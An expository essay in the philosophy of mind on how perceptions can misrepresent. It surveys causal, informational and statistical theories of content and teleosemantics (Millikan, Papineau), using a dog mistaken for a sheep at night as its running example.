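# Misrepresentation in Perception and the Teleosemantic Theory of Mental Content

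## What it takes for a perception to be wrong

A mental state misrepresents when it presents the world as being some way that it is not. Beliefs, memories and perceptions can all misrepresent. Since the 1970s philosophers have tried to explain, in terms a natural scientist could accept, how a physical state of a brain can be wrong about anything. One family of answers, *teleosemantics*, holds that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on biological functions, usually understood as what natural selection favoured certain organs and processes for doing.

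A common example comes from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind*. Someone looks across a field at night and sees a dog as a sheep. In *Chapter 8*, a commentary on one chapter of that book, Kiefer (2014) asks why this is an inaccurate perception of a dog as a sheep, and not an accurate perception of something in the wider class "sheep or dog at night". Most people feel sure that the perception is inaccurate, but it is surprisingly hard to name the facts about the observer, the dog and the field that make it so.

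The observer is in a *representation*, a state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Its *content* is what it represents as being the case, roughly that there is a sheep over there. The content fixes the representation's accuracy conditions, the way the world has to be for the representation to be accurate. The *vehicle* is the physical state that carries the content, presumably the firing of some set of neurons. The vehicle need not be faulty when the dog causes those neurons to fire. The perception is wrong because its content doesn't match what is in the field. A theory that allows for error therefore has to allow what causes the vehicle to differ from what the vehicle is about.

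In an illusion, the observer perceives a real thing that appears to have a feature it lacks, as when two lines of equal length look unequal. In a hallucination, the observer seems to perceive something when nothing of the kind is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) explains that both threaten the ordinary idea that experience puts people in direct touch with the world, which is why philosophers have long worried about them. They also pose a different problem for a theory of content, which must explain how a perception can have a content like "sheep" when no sheep is there to supply it. The case in the field is closer to illusion, because the observer sees a real animal but mistakes its kind.

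Ignorance is different from misperception. An observer who can make out only that some four-legged animal is standing in the field has missed something but is not mistaken about anything. In an exchange with Hohwy, Kiefer contrasts errors of omission with errors of commission and argues that a perception that has not yet settled some question is incomplete rather than mistaken.

Malfunction, a fault in the perceptual equipment, does not always coincide with error either. The observer's eyes and brain may be working properly that night, with the error due only to poor light. Someone with a damaged retina may see nothing in one part of the visual field, which is ignorance rather than error. And a person on a drug could hallucinate a sheep in a field that happens to contain one, so that the content is true even though the equipment is faulty.

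### Two questions about representation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two things that a theory in this area has to explain. The first is representational status, which is what makes a state a representation rather than merely a physical state with causes and effects. The second is content determination, which is what gives a representation its particular content. Philosophers have put far more work into explaining content determination.

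A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on all other days. If the state could never be false, whatever the weather, it would be hard to see in what sense it was a belief about the weather.

Smoke means fire, and twelve rings in a stump mean, given ordinary seasons, twelve years of growth. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts the spots on a girl called Colleen, which guarantee that she has measles, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which anyone can say when she is well. Fred Dretske used the word *indication* for a guaranteed relation like that between the spots and the disease. A perception, like the sentence, must be able to be false. But its meaning cannot come from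 an agreement among people about how to use it, as the meaning of the sentence or the sign "%" does, because people could not make such agreements unless their thoughts already had content.

### The crude causal theory

The simplest proposal is that mental states get their content from their causes, so that a state means "sheep" because sheep cause it. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper opened the modern discussion, compared this to a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins equally, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was involved in producing it.

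Jerry Fodor, a leading critic of this idea, called it the *crude causal theory*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a state R has the content "there is an F here" if and only if the presence of an F causes every R. *Covariance II*, a chapter by the philosopher Robert Cummins, explains step by step how this rules out error. Cummins's example is a cat that someone takes for a dog, but the steps below apply his argument to the dog in the field.

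1. The dog causes a state of type R in the observer.
2. R means "sheep". (This has to be true if the observer is making the mistake that everyone supposes.)
3. The dog is not a sheep.
4. By the crude causal theory, R means whatever causes states of type R.
5. Sheep cause Rs and, by step 1, so does a dog at night. R therefore means "sheep or dog at night", which contradicts step 2.
6. There is a dog in the field, and it is night. R is accurate.

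The same argument applies to representations of things other than dogs. Anything that causes an R becomes part of R's content, so each apparent mistake is a reason to redescribe the content to include its cause, and under the new description R is not mistaken.

Cummins gives two reasons why we can't exclude dogs by counting only *reliable* causes of R. First, if we describe the circumstances in enough detail (this dog, this distance, this much moonlight), the dog does cause R reliably, since it did so in exactly those circumstances. Second, some mistakes are systematic. A person who always takes shrews for mice is mistaken, even though shrews cause their "mouse" state with complete reliability.

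In its strict form, the theory requires that *all* and *only* instances of a property cause the state that represents it. The "only" requirement makes error impossible, as the steps above show, and the "all" requirement makes ignorance impossible too. If nobody sees a sheep behind a hedge, that sheep doesn't cause R in anyone, so R could not stand for sheep in general. Perceivers would have to be omniscient about sheep, which Fodor himself found preposterous.

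### The disjunction problem and the distality problem

Step 5 contains the *disjunction problem*, which Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" made famous. If a state occurs in response to sheep, and sometimes to dogs at night, why does it mean "sheep" and not "sheep or dog at night"?

Accepting the disjunctive content leaves no room for perceptual error. Suppose an observer takes a dog for a sheep at night, then walks across the field, sees the dog properly and admits to having been wrong. If the earlier state meant "sheep or dog at night", it was accurate, and the observer had made no mistake. The same treatment would eliminate every other perceptual mistake. If representations must be able to misrepresent, there would then be no reason to call these states representations.

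The crude causal theory can also assign the wrong content when no one has made a mistake. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, points out that musing about horses can lead someone to muse about cows. This involves no error, yet the theory has to include horse-thoughts in the content of "cow". Similarly, a state that means "dog" can be caused by a dose of LSD, a blow to the head, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?". Because error is only one way for a state to have the wrong sort of cause, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* caution that it may be too quick to treat the disjunction problem and the possibility of false belief as two aspects of the same issue.

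The dog reflects a little moonlight, the light forms a pattern on the observer's retina, signals travel up the optic nerve, and R occurs. Every earlier step in this chain is a cause of R. The *distality problem* is to explain why R is about an animal on the far side of a field and not about the pattern on the retina. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, the philosopher Justin Garson poses the same problem with a snake and a snake-shaped retinal impression.

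Requiring a tighter connection between a state and its cause makes this worse. Kiefer, drawing on work by Chris Eliasmith, notes that each link in the causal chain adds noise, so a physical state carries more information about its near causes than about its distant ones. If R represented whatever it correlates with best, perception would be about the nervous system. This would also rule out error, though for a different reason than before. R would represent a pattern on the retina, and that pattern really was there, whichever animal produced it.

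A solution to one problem may not solve the other. If a principle excludes dogs, so that only sheep count towards the content of R, R may still be about the patterns that sheep cast on retinas. A principle that makes R about animals rather than retinal patterns can still leave its content as "sheep or dogs". Philosophers who try to repair the causal theory look for a way to distinguish the causes that fix content from other causes without relying on words such as "means" or "about", which would assume what the theory is supposed to explain.

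### Functions, and failing to perform them

In biology, a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. For example, one function of the pineal gland, in the brain, is to secrete the hormone melatonin. If an injury leaves someone's pineal gland unable to secrete any, the gland still has that function, so it is malfunctioning. Proponents of teleosemantic theories try to explain perceptual error in the same way, as a failure to perform some function. How well this works depends on what a function is.

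Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends the account that most of these theories adopt, on which the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Buller, in *Etiological theories*, suggests that this short formula abbreviates a fuller one, and quotes Neander's. An item X of an organism O has as a proper function to do that which earlier items of X's type did, where their doing it met two conditions:

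- it contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, both through their own offspring and through those of relatives);
- it caused natural selection to select the genotype of which X is the bodily expression.

Hearts pump blood, and they also thump. Ancestral hearts did both, but the genes for building hearts spread because pumping kept animals alive to breed. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart, and thumping is only a side effect. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because the disease does not change what earlier hearts did. A function that depends on a history of causes in this way is called an *etiological function*.

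Philosophers disagree about how far back the relevant history should reach. Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, because a trait can lose its earlier function. Penguins' flippers, for example, descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Other versions also count learning within a single lifetime.

The best-known rival account defines functions without appeal to history. In *Functional analysis* (1975), Cummins starts from the way scientists explain a complex system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the system's parts. A part x has the function of φ-ing in a system s, relative to an analysis of s's ability to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and the analysis adequately explains the ability to ψ partly by appeal to x's capacity to φ. Functions in this sense are called *causal-role functions*.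 For example, the heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes. But one could also analyse how the circulatory system makes its characteristic noise, and so give the heart the function of throbbing. Cummins replies that such an analysis explains very little, because the part's capacity is hardly simpler than the whole's or different in kind from it. He thinks talk of functions makes less sense the less there is to explain, though he concedes that this is a matter of degree.

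Cummins has a good case against tying functions to present usefulness. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive as a species, biologists would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly. But an etiological account is compatible with this, at least until the past selection is too old to count, so the example does not favour causal-role accounts over historical ones. The two sides disagree more sharply about what functions explain. Cummins thinks a part's function explains what the system containing it can do, and never why the part is there. Garson replies that biologists who report that zebra stripes deter biting flies often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. Deterring flies can help explain why zebras have stripes if the stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies and selection preserved stripes as a result.

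For the theory of error, the important difference is what happens when something breaks. Cummins holds that a thing whose function in a system is to pump must be capable of pumping there. Because a capacity can go unexercised, a thing can keep its causal-role function in bad conditions, but it loses that function if it loses the capacity. A heart that can no longer pump therefore no longer has pumping as its causal-role function, and so it is not failing at anything. Millikan makes this objection to non-historical accounts in general in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). Defenders of those accounts have replied either that malfunction is only statistical abnormality or that biology can do without the notion of malfunction.

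The example of the dog in the field does not show which of the two accounts is right, because an observer with healthy eyes can still tell sheep from dogs in daylight. Damaged perceptual systems are harder cases for Cummins.

The historical account may also have trouble with malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, responds to Paul Sheldon Davies's argument that etiological theories cannot accommodate it. Davies argues, roughly, that if hearts form a type because of what selection favoured them for doing, then an organ that cannot do it does not belong to the type, and so never had the function. The natural reply is to sort organs by descent. A diseased heart is a heart because it developed from the same inherited plan as its predecessors' hearts, whatever it can do now.

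When teleosemantic theorists say what an organ is "supposed to" do, they are describing a standard that past selection set and that a present item may or may not meet. They deny that they are deriving an "ought" from an "is", a step philosophers have been wary of since David Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use "normative" of functions only to mean that malfunction is possible, and they can agree that no claim about what ought to happen follows from a function without some further premise. For example, a tapeworm's hooks are supposed to grip the wall of the gut, but nobody has any reason to help them. The standard also has to be independent of anyone's purposes. If the functions of perceptual systems came from a designer's intentions, the theory would be explaining the content of one mind by the content of another.

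A physical state could fail to meet a descriptive standard of this kind, but we would still have to show that the standard picks out sheep, rather than the wider category of sheep or dogs, or patterns on the retina. In *Mental Content*, Schulte (2023) discusses causal, informational and teleological accounts, as well as structuralist accounts, which appeal to how inner states are organised, and theories that ground content in conscious experience or in the stance of an interpreter. It remains open whether the content of the observer's state, which makes the state wrong about the dog, depends on its present causes, the past selection of the system that produced it, the present organisation of that system, or something else.

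## Content from reliable causes and statistical dependence

On the simplest account, content would depend only on present causes and probabilities, provided someone can say which causes count. Researchers could then find out what a state represents by measurement. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, describes such work on H1, a neuron about four synapses behind the light receptors of the blowfly. Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek tethered a fly, recorded from the neuron for a long time, and estimated how often each firing rate occurred with each speed of the image. They found that the firing depended most on horizontal speed in the visual field. If someone flashed several still lights in quick succession to create an illusion of movement, the neuron would fire as though something had moved. Eliasmith concludes, without appealing to what flies evolved to do, that the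 neuron would then represent a movement that isn't there.

This approach also makes error seem less mysterious. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) treats misrepresentation as part of the normal working of a noisy categorization system. This fits the example of the dog in the field, where nothing is wrong with the observer's eyes. It also fits learned concepts such as "football", which natural selection can hardly have shaped individually.

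Usher adds a case in which neurons' present responses differ from their past ones. Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and some neurons in the prefrontal cortex came to respond to cats. After the task changed, some responded to long-legged animals instead. Usher thinks they now represent long-legged animals. A historical theory could agree by counting only the most recent training, but he suspects its defenders would be choosing that training because it matches what the cells do now.

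### Good conditions and good lessons

Dennis Stampe proposed that a state's content depends only on what causes it under what he called *fidelity conditions*. The number of rings in a tree matches its age in years only if the seasons have been normal. Similarly, R, the state of the observer in the field, means "sheep" if sheep are what cause it in good light, at a moderate distance, with nothing in the way.

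The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections, most of them from Jerry Fodor. Requiring good light does not exclude the pattern on the retina as R's content, because that pattern is also there by day. It is also unclear why R should mean "sheep" rather than "sheep in good light", or why, even if it does mean "sheep" by day, it should keep that meaning after dark. Someone could just as well say that R means "sheep or dog" at night, which would make the night-time sighting accurate.

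The good conditions are also hard to spell out. A sheep is sure to cause R only if the observer pays attention and draws the right inferences from what she already knows, but knowledge and inference are among the things a theory of content is supposed to explain. Fodor replied that the theory needs only the correlation between sheep and R, whatever mechanism maintains it. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, compares this to defining caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition picks something out without explaining it. The comparison challenges Fodor's reply as an explanation of content, though the condition might still be true of every state that has content.

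Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gave the approach a more exact form. On his definition, R carries the information that there is a sheep if and only if two things hold:

- given R and certain background conditions, the probability that there is a sheep is 1;
- given the background conditions alone, that probability is less than 1.

The background, or *channel conditions*, is whatever has to stay fixed for the signal to be reliable. The height of a column of mercury depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so it guarantees a temperature only while the pressure is steady. A state usually carries many pieces of information, since a state that guarantees that a sheep is present also guarantees that an animal is present. Dretske took the state's content to be, roughly, the most specific of these pieces.

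This relation is indication, and nothing can indicate falsely. Dretske therefore added a learning period to allow for error. A teacher shows a child sheep and other animals in good conditions until R occurs only for sheep. During the lessons, the probability of a sheep given R is 1, which fixes R's content. If a dog later causes R at night, R is false.

Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning stops. That may not matter much, since the learning period can have an end even if the end is vague. His other objection is more serious. If a dog had appeared in the dark on the last day of lessons, it would have caused R. So the child had acquired a state that responds to sheep and to dogs in the dark, and it is hard to say why the lessons gave it the content "sheep" unless we appeal to what the teacher meant to teach.

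Dretske could answer that darkness breaks the channel conditions, so what would have happened in the dark is irrelevant. But this repeats Stampe's answer, and the rule about specificity makes it worse. Throughout the lessons, R guaranteed a sheep in daylight, which is more specific than a sheep, so the rule, taken at face value, gives R the content "sheep in daylight". R is then false even when the observer sees a real sheep at night. Dretske later turned to functions.

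### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own proposal was to rank the causes. Sheep cause R because they have a certain look. A dog at night causes R because in the dark it has that look too. So if sheep didn't cause R, dogs at night wouldn't either. The reverse is false, because the observer could learn to tell the animals apart in the dark, and sheep would go on causing R. The dogs' connection to R depends on the sheep's connection, but the sheep's does not depend on the dogs'. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, R means "sheep" if:

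- it is a law that sheep cause R;
- anything else that causes R does so only because sheep do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of what came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, yet salivating doesn't mean "food". Fodor answers that breaking the connection with food today would not instantly break the connection with the bell.

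These conditions concern laws, not past encounters with sheep. A law might connect unicorns with thoughts of unicorns even though there are no unicorns. In this form, then, the theory requires no actual history of either the species or the individual.

Cummins doubts that the dependence is really asymmetric. Sheep could stop causing R in two ways. If the sheep look no longer causes R, dogs at night stop causing it too, as Fodor needs. But if sheep lose that look, perhaps through a disfiguring disease, dogs at night still have it and still cause R. To get the asymmetry, Fodor has to suppose that the look stops causing R when he asks about sheep, but that dogs at night lose the look when he asks about dogs. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against this, but he finds it hard to believe that R means "sheep" *because* of such a contrived pair of conditionals.

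He also describes a girl called Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she practises on shrews. She has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one, but she knows that only a mouse will work. Her state seems to mean "mouse", and shrews seem to cause it falsely. But she would not have the state if the tribe didn't need mice, and mice would not cause it if she hadn't trained on shrews, so neither the connection to mice nor the connection to shrews is more basic. Fodor replies that we should ignore how she learned and look only at her present dispositions. That excludes the training, but it is not obvious which of her present dispositions supports "mouse" as the meaning.

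Retinal patterns are also a problem for this theory. Suppose sheep cause R through a single retinal pattern. Sheep would stop causing R if the pattern did, but the pattern would still cause R if sheep changed their appearance. The pattern is then the more basic cause, so R is about the retina. In reality, sheep produce countless patterns, as well as bleats and smells, and could still cause R if any one of these stopped causing it. But each pattern would also still cause R if sheep changed their appearance, so there is no basic cause and the theory gives R no content.

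Perhaps the hardest thing to explain is why the dependence should hold. R is a pattern of neural firing, and an electrode in the right place could produce it whether or not sheep do. A defender who says that dogs cause R only because observers mistake them for sheep is already assuming that R means "sheep".

### Which content matches best

Usher and Eliasmith rank causes by probability instead. Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) proposes that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, which need not include its actual cause on a given occasion. Eliasmith says that a neural state's content depends on the set of causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". R may depend most on a dog on one night but on sheep over all conditions, and this mismatch is the error.

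Both measure dependence by *mutual information*, which has two versions that give different results. Suppose an observer has 100 encounters: 45 with sheep by day, 5 with sheep at night, 45 with dogs by day and 5 with dogs at night. R occurs for every sheep and for 4 of the 5 dogs at night, 54 times in all.

The average version measures how much knowing whether a content holds reduces uncertainty about whether R occurs, averaged over all the encounters. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If we don't know which animal is present, the uncertainty about R is 0.995 bits. If the animal is a sheep, R always occurs, so no uncertainty remains. If it is a dog, R occurs 4 times in 50, which leaves 0.402 bits. Half the encounters are with dogs, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.201 bits. Knowing whether "sheep" holds therefore reduces the uncertainty about R by 0.995 −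 0.201 ≈ 0.79 bits on average.

The same calculation for "sheep or dog at night" starts with the 55 encounters in which that content holds. R occurs in 54 of them, which leaves 0.131 bits of uncertainty about R. In the other 45 encounters R never occurs, so no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.131 ≈ 0.072 bits, so R shares 0.995 − 0.072 ≈ 0.92 bits with the disjunction.

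Pointwise mutual information concerns single events. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of R given the content to the overall probability of R.

| | "Sheep" | "Sheep or dog at night" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the content, given R | 0.93 | 1 |
| Probability of R, given the content | 1 | 0.98 |
| Average mutual information | 0.79 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.89 bits | 0.86 bits |

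On the average version, the content is the disjunction unless something else excludes it. The average version also can't distinguish "sheep" from "dog" in this field, because every animal there is one or the other. Knowing that an animal is a sheep is the same as knowing that it is not a dog, so "sheep" and "dog" both score 0.79.

Eliasmith defines both versions but uses the pointwise one to defend his theory, and Usher's comparisons amount to it as well. On that version "sheep" scores highest, but "sheep by day" ties with it, since R also occurs for every sheep by day. If R failed to occur for a single sheep at night, "sheep by day" would score higher, and the theory would count every correct sighting of a sheep at night as a mistake. The pointwise version can therefore easily favour a content that is too narrow, whereas the average version favours one that is too wide.

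Eliasmith has a rule that excludes both rivals. Dependence has to be measured under all stimulus conditions, and he thinks it contradictory to ask how R depends, under *all* conditions, on something defined by *one* condition, such as a dog at night. He suggests that conditions are physical variables relating the object to the perceiver, such as distance and illumination. He admits that changes in these can be difficult to separate from gradual changes in the object itself, and he would either rely on biology's classification of kinds to separate them or leave the matter to psychophysics. The rule seems to exclude "sheep or dog at night", but it doesn't exclude "sheep-looking animal", which mentions no condition and covers much the same encounters.

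He also accepts some disjunctions. In his terms, a person who can never tell cats from dogs, and calls them all dogs, makes no *personal* mistake, because that person's state depends equally on both. The mistake is *social*, because other people's states distinguish the animals. Someone who always takes shrews for mice would be in the same position. This account may be acceptable for speakers of a shared language, but it is less clear what a social mistake could be for an animal whose whole species confuses two things.

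Usher restricts the comparison differently, to other kinds "known by the network". "Dog at night" is presumably not among them, and "dog" is easily ruled out, since only 4 of 50 dogs cause R. Robert Rupert's *best test theory* similarly restricts the candidates to natural kinds. But if a network knows a kind by having a state that represents it, Usher's restriction assumes some content in order to explain the rest. To avoid this, he would need to describe that knowledge in terms of the network's responses alone.

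These theories handle frequent error well. Suppose that one in a hundred of a nervous bird's encounters is with a cat. Its alarm state occurs at every cat and at 60 per cent of everything else, so about 98 per cent of its alarms are false. The alarm still represents cats, because it is more likely to occur when the bird encounters a cat than when it encounters something else. Eliasmith proves that this holds however rare cats are.

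Mimicry is a harder case for theories on which a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián discuss the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. If a predator's "bee" state occurs as readily for droneflies as for bees, the theory can't determine which of the two it represents. If bees evolve to look less like droneflies, so that the state occurs more readily for droneflies, then it represents droneflies, which doesn't explain why the predator refuses a harmless meal. Perhaps the state only means "bee-looking thing", which is plausible for a simple animal. That answer doesn't work for people, who can think about bees and may still mistake most of the droneflies they meet for bees.

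Artiga and Sebastián also object that, on these theories, killing some of the animals a state represents could change the state's content. This objection holds for the average version of mutual information but not for the pointwise version, because killing bees does not change how readily each remaining bee causes the state. They also object to Usher's added condition that a state represents a thing only if that thing is more probable given this state than given any other state. Under this condition, no two states could represent the same thing, yet a network for vision and a network for hearing might both represent the path of one moving object.

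### Can probabilities do it alone?

As Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, if a belief's content is whatever the belief is positively correlated with, the belief can obviously be false. But R is positively correlated with sheep, with the disjunction and with a pattern on the retina, and the theory has to specify which of them is R's content.

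Roche and Sober ask whether any *purely probabilistic* causal theory can do this. Such a theory uses only a list of candidate contents and the probabilities connecting them with R. They examine seven basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some can solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but Roche and Sober argue that none can solve both. They call the joint task "the hard problem".

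An example with sheep illustrates their main argument. Suppose that sheep affect R only through a certain retinal pattern, which makes R more likely, and that sheep don't always produce the pattern. The probability of R given a sheep is then a weighted average of the probability of R with the pattern, which is high, and the probability of R without it, which is lower. This average must be below the higher probability, so the pattern makes R more probable than a sheep does. Any theory on which R represents whatever makes R most probable therefore implies that R represents the pattern rather than sheep. If sheep always produced the pattern, both would make R equally probable.

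The alternative is that R represents whatever it makes most probable. This can pick out a cause at the right distance from R. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, the middle link of a causal chain, which corresponds to the sheep, has a probability of 0.676 given R, compared with 0.632 for the link nearest to R and 0.637 for a more distant one. But a disjunction is never less probable than its parts, and it is more probable if R sometimes occurs with each of them. A theory of this kind therefore always ranks "sheep or dog at night" above "sheep" as the content of R.

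Average mutual information does no better, because information about the sheep can only be lost along the causal chain. If some sheep-like pattern occurred in exactly the 54 encounters in which R occurs, its mutual information with R would be the full 0.995 bits.

The proofs work for the basic theories, but the treatment of the combinations has a gap. Several of the theories compare a content with every "distinct" rival, and a footnote defines "distinct" as logically independent. "Sheep" entails "sheep or dog at night", so by that definition they aren't rivals, but the proofs treat them as rivals. If we take the footnote literally, one combination does solve the hard problem. It makes X the content if R raises the probability of X and makes X more probable than any logically independent rival. Roche and Sober's own numerical examples show this. In their example for the disjunction problem,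 R raises the probability of X from 0.18 to 0.39 and lowers that of the disjunction from 0.82 to 0.61, so only X meets both conditions.

The theory can be repaired by letting all non-equivalent contents compete. This is surely the intended rule, since the problem is to choose between a narrow content and a wider one. The loophole would be of little use anyway. In the field, R raises the probability of "sheep" from 0.5 to 0.93 and the probability of the disjunction from 0.55 to 1, so both contents pass and the theory doesn't determine which one R has.

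Roche and Sober found one exception themselves. A theory can solve both problems if it squares the probability of a content given R, subtracts the square of that content's overall probability, and picks the content with the largest result. They can offer no reason for squaring. They also prove that the theory fails whenever each half of the disjunction makes R more likely. In the field example, R has a probability of 0.54 overall, 1 given a sheep, and 0.8 given a dog at night. "Sheep" scores 0.61 and the disjunction 0.70, so the theory picks the disjunction. Roche and Sober tried only a few formal tools, so they don't conclude that the whole approach is hopeless.

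A defender could object that sheep cause thousands of different retinal patterns, so R makes a sheep more probable than any one of them. Roche and Sober reply that R still doesn't make a sheep more probable than the disjunction of all the patterns. Having many patterns also doesn't help a theory that asks what makes R most probable, because any one pattern that always triggers R makes R at least as probable as a sheep does.

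The defender might do better to exclude retinal patterns from the list of candidates. Roche and Sober's theories take that list as given, and Usher, Rupert and Eliasmith all restrict it, so the result doesn't refute any of their theories as they stand. But then something other than probability is excluding the retina. Eliasmith argues that sheep, unlike photons, are the common source of sights, sounds and smells, and that they are the simpler referent. The first point is a fact about the causes of R, but a disjunction of the sights, sounds and smells would still match R at least as well as sheep do. The choice between them therefore depends on simplicity, and it is unclear why the simplicity of a description should fix what a neuron is about.

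He also requires that no computation inside the brain connect the referent to the state. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this still allows photons as referents, and that it wrongly excludes brain states that represent other states of the brain or body. Restricting referents to natural kinds raises a similar difficulty. If patterns of neural activity count as a natural kind, the problem returns, and if they don't, no state could ever represent them. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a state may correlate best with something near yet have the function of representing something far away. They add that, if so, it is no longer obvious what the correlation contributes to the theory.

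## Content from how a signal is used

On causal and statistical theories, a state's content is among the things that produce the state. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who both published their theories in 1984, look instead at what an animal does because of the state and what must be true for that behaviour to succeed. Suppose the observer in the field is a shepherd who wants to bring in the last of the flock. Walking over to the animal will help only if it is a sheep. It won't help if the animal is a dog, or if there is a sheep-like pattern on the shepherd's retina but no sheep in the field. "Sheep" therefore seems a better candidate for the content than either "sheep or dog at night" or "sheep-like retinal pattern".

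### Producers, consumers and mapping rules

Philosophers often call Millikan's theory *biosemantics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that every representation has a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it, and that natural selection or learning must have adapted the two to each other. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. In perception, the producer and consumer are parts of one animal. In a simple case, a sensory system produces an inner state and a motor system acts on it.

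To find out what the splash represents, we ask why diving after a splash helped beavers survive on the past occasions when it did. It helped because there was danger nearby. On other occasions the beavers dived for nothing and wasted their energy. Millikan calls the danger a *Normal condition* for the success of the dive. "Normal", with a capital N, is a technical term for a condition that we have to mention to explain how the behaviour helped on the occasions that led selection to preserve it. Such a condition need not be usual. The splash therefore represents danger, and a splash when there is no danger is false.

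The time and place of a splash are also part of the signal. A splash represents danger where and when it occurs, so a splash elsewhere an hour later represents danger at that place and time. Millikan describes this as a *mapping rule*, which pairs each possible signal with a state of affairs so that changes in the signal match changes in what it represents.

The honeybee's waggle dance varies in more ways. The angle of the dancer's run from the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the length of the run matches the distance to the nectar. If the dancer turns 10 degrees further from the vertical, the dance represents nectar 10 degrees further from the direction of the sun. Shea (2013) points out in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that perhaps no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees. Such a dance would still have a content, because it falls under the same rule that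 explains how bees found nectar by following other dances.

Millikan treats this match between signals and the world as the basic relation in representation, and brings in function to account for error. Shea argues that function alone determines content. If there are as many possible dances as possible nectar sites, a random pairing would match each dance with one site just as well as the pairing by angle does. Under the random pairing, some relation among the sites, however strange, would still correspond to turning the dance by 10 degrees. The pairing by angle is special because bees that followed it found nectar. On this reading, past success determines the content, and the mapping rule describes the result.

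In *A Bet With Peacocke*, a reply to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, Millikan (2021) explains how a dance nobody has performed before can have a function that depends on evolutionary history. The new dance gets its function from the mechanism behind all the dances. She compares this to the calluses of identical twins, one with calluses on the left fingertips from playing the violin and the other with one on the right thumb from playing the clarinet. Selection favoured a mechanism that thickens skin wherever something keeps rubbing it, so each callus has the function of protecting the spot underneath, even if no ancestor had a callus there. Millikan extends this to learned concepts, which could include Usher's example of "football", but her answer is less complete there, since she grants that we don't yet know much about the general principles of how people develop concepts.

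Millikan holds that the producer matters to content as well as the consumer, though many readers have taken her to hold that only the consumer does. A producer can have the job of making signals that fit a rule only if earlier producers had some systematic way of making them fit, at least in some conditions, and consumers benefited as a result. For a dance to lead to food, the bees also need mild weather, clean air and a route without bee-eaters. But the dance does not represent the absence of bee-eaters, because dancers have no way of varying the dance according to whether there are bee-eaters on the route, and the other bees have no way of using such a variation. The dance only has to have matched the position of nectar often enough for bees to benefit, whereas Dretske's indication would require it to guarantee nectar.

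The theory requires producer and consumer to be adapted to each other, so it is unclear what it implies about deception between species. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the flashes with which *Photinus* females answer their mates, and eat the males that approach. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, thinks that these flashes do not count as true on Millikan's account, but mentions a dispute over whether a mimic that has never cooperated with its victims can send them a false signal. The dispute may matter little for perception, because the male's eyes and muscles have a history of working together, so his visual state can be false even if the flash is not a false signal.

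### Papineau's conditions for success

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the idea a general form with four elements:

- R, a state or signal that a producer makes;
- B, the behaviour with which a consumer responds to R;
- E, the end that the consumer has the function of achieving;
- C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E.

A signal R represents C, the condition under which the behaviour B that it prompts produces an effect E. Papineau's example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya, which Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler described in 1980. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at a second and look down at a third. If R is the second call, then B is looking up, E is survival, and C is an eagle overhead, since that is when looking up saves a monkey's life. The call therefore means "eagle", even if the callers also regularly give it for fast-moving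 clouds and low-flying aeroplanes.

For Papineau, the monkeys interpret the call only in the sense that they act in a way that suits the presence of an eagle. If interpreting the call meant having a further thought about eagles, we would have to explain the content of that thought as well.

Every organ ultimately contributes to survival and reproduction. If E always stood for these, it would be hard to see how representations could be about anything more specific than what helps an animal survive. Papineau therefore borrows Neander's notion of a *specific function*, the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have when we break a system down into its parts. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. It also helps to circulate oxygen, but if no oxygen circulates, the lungs may be at fault.

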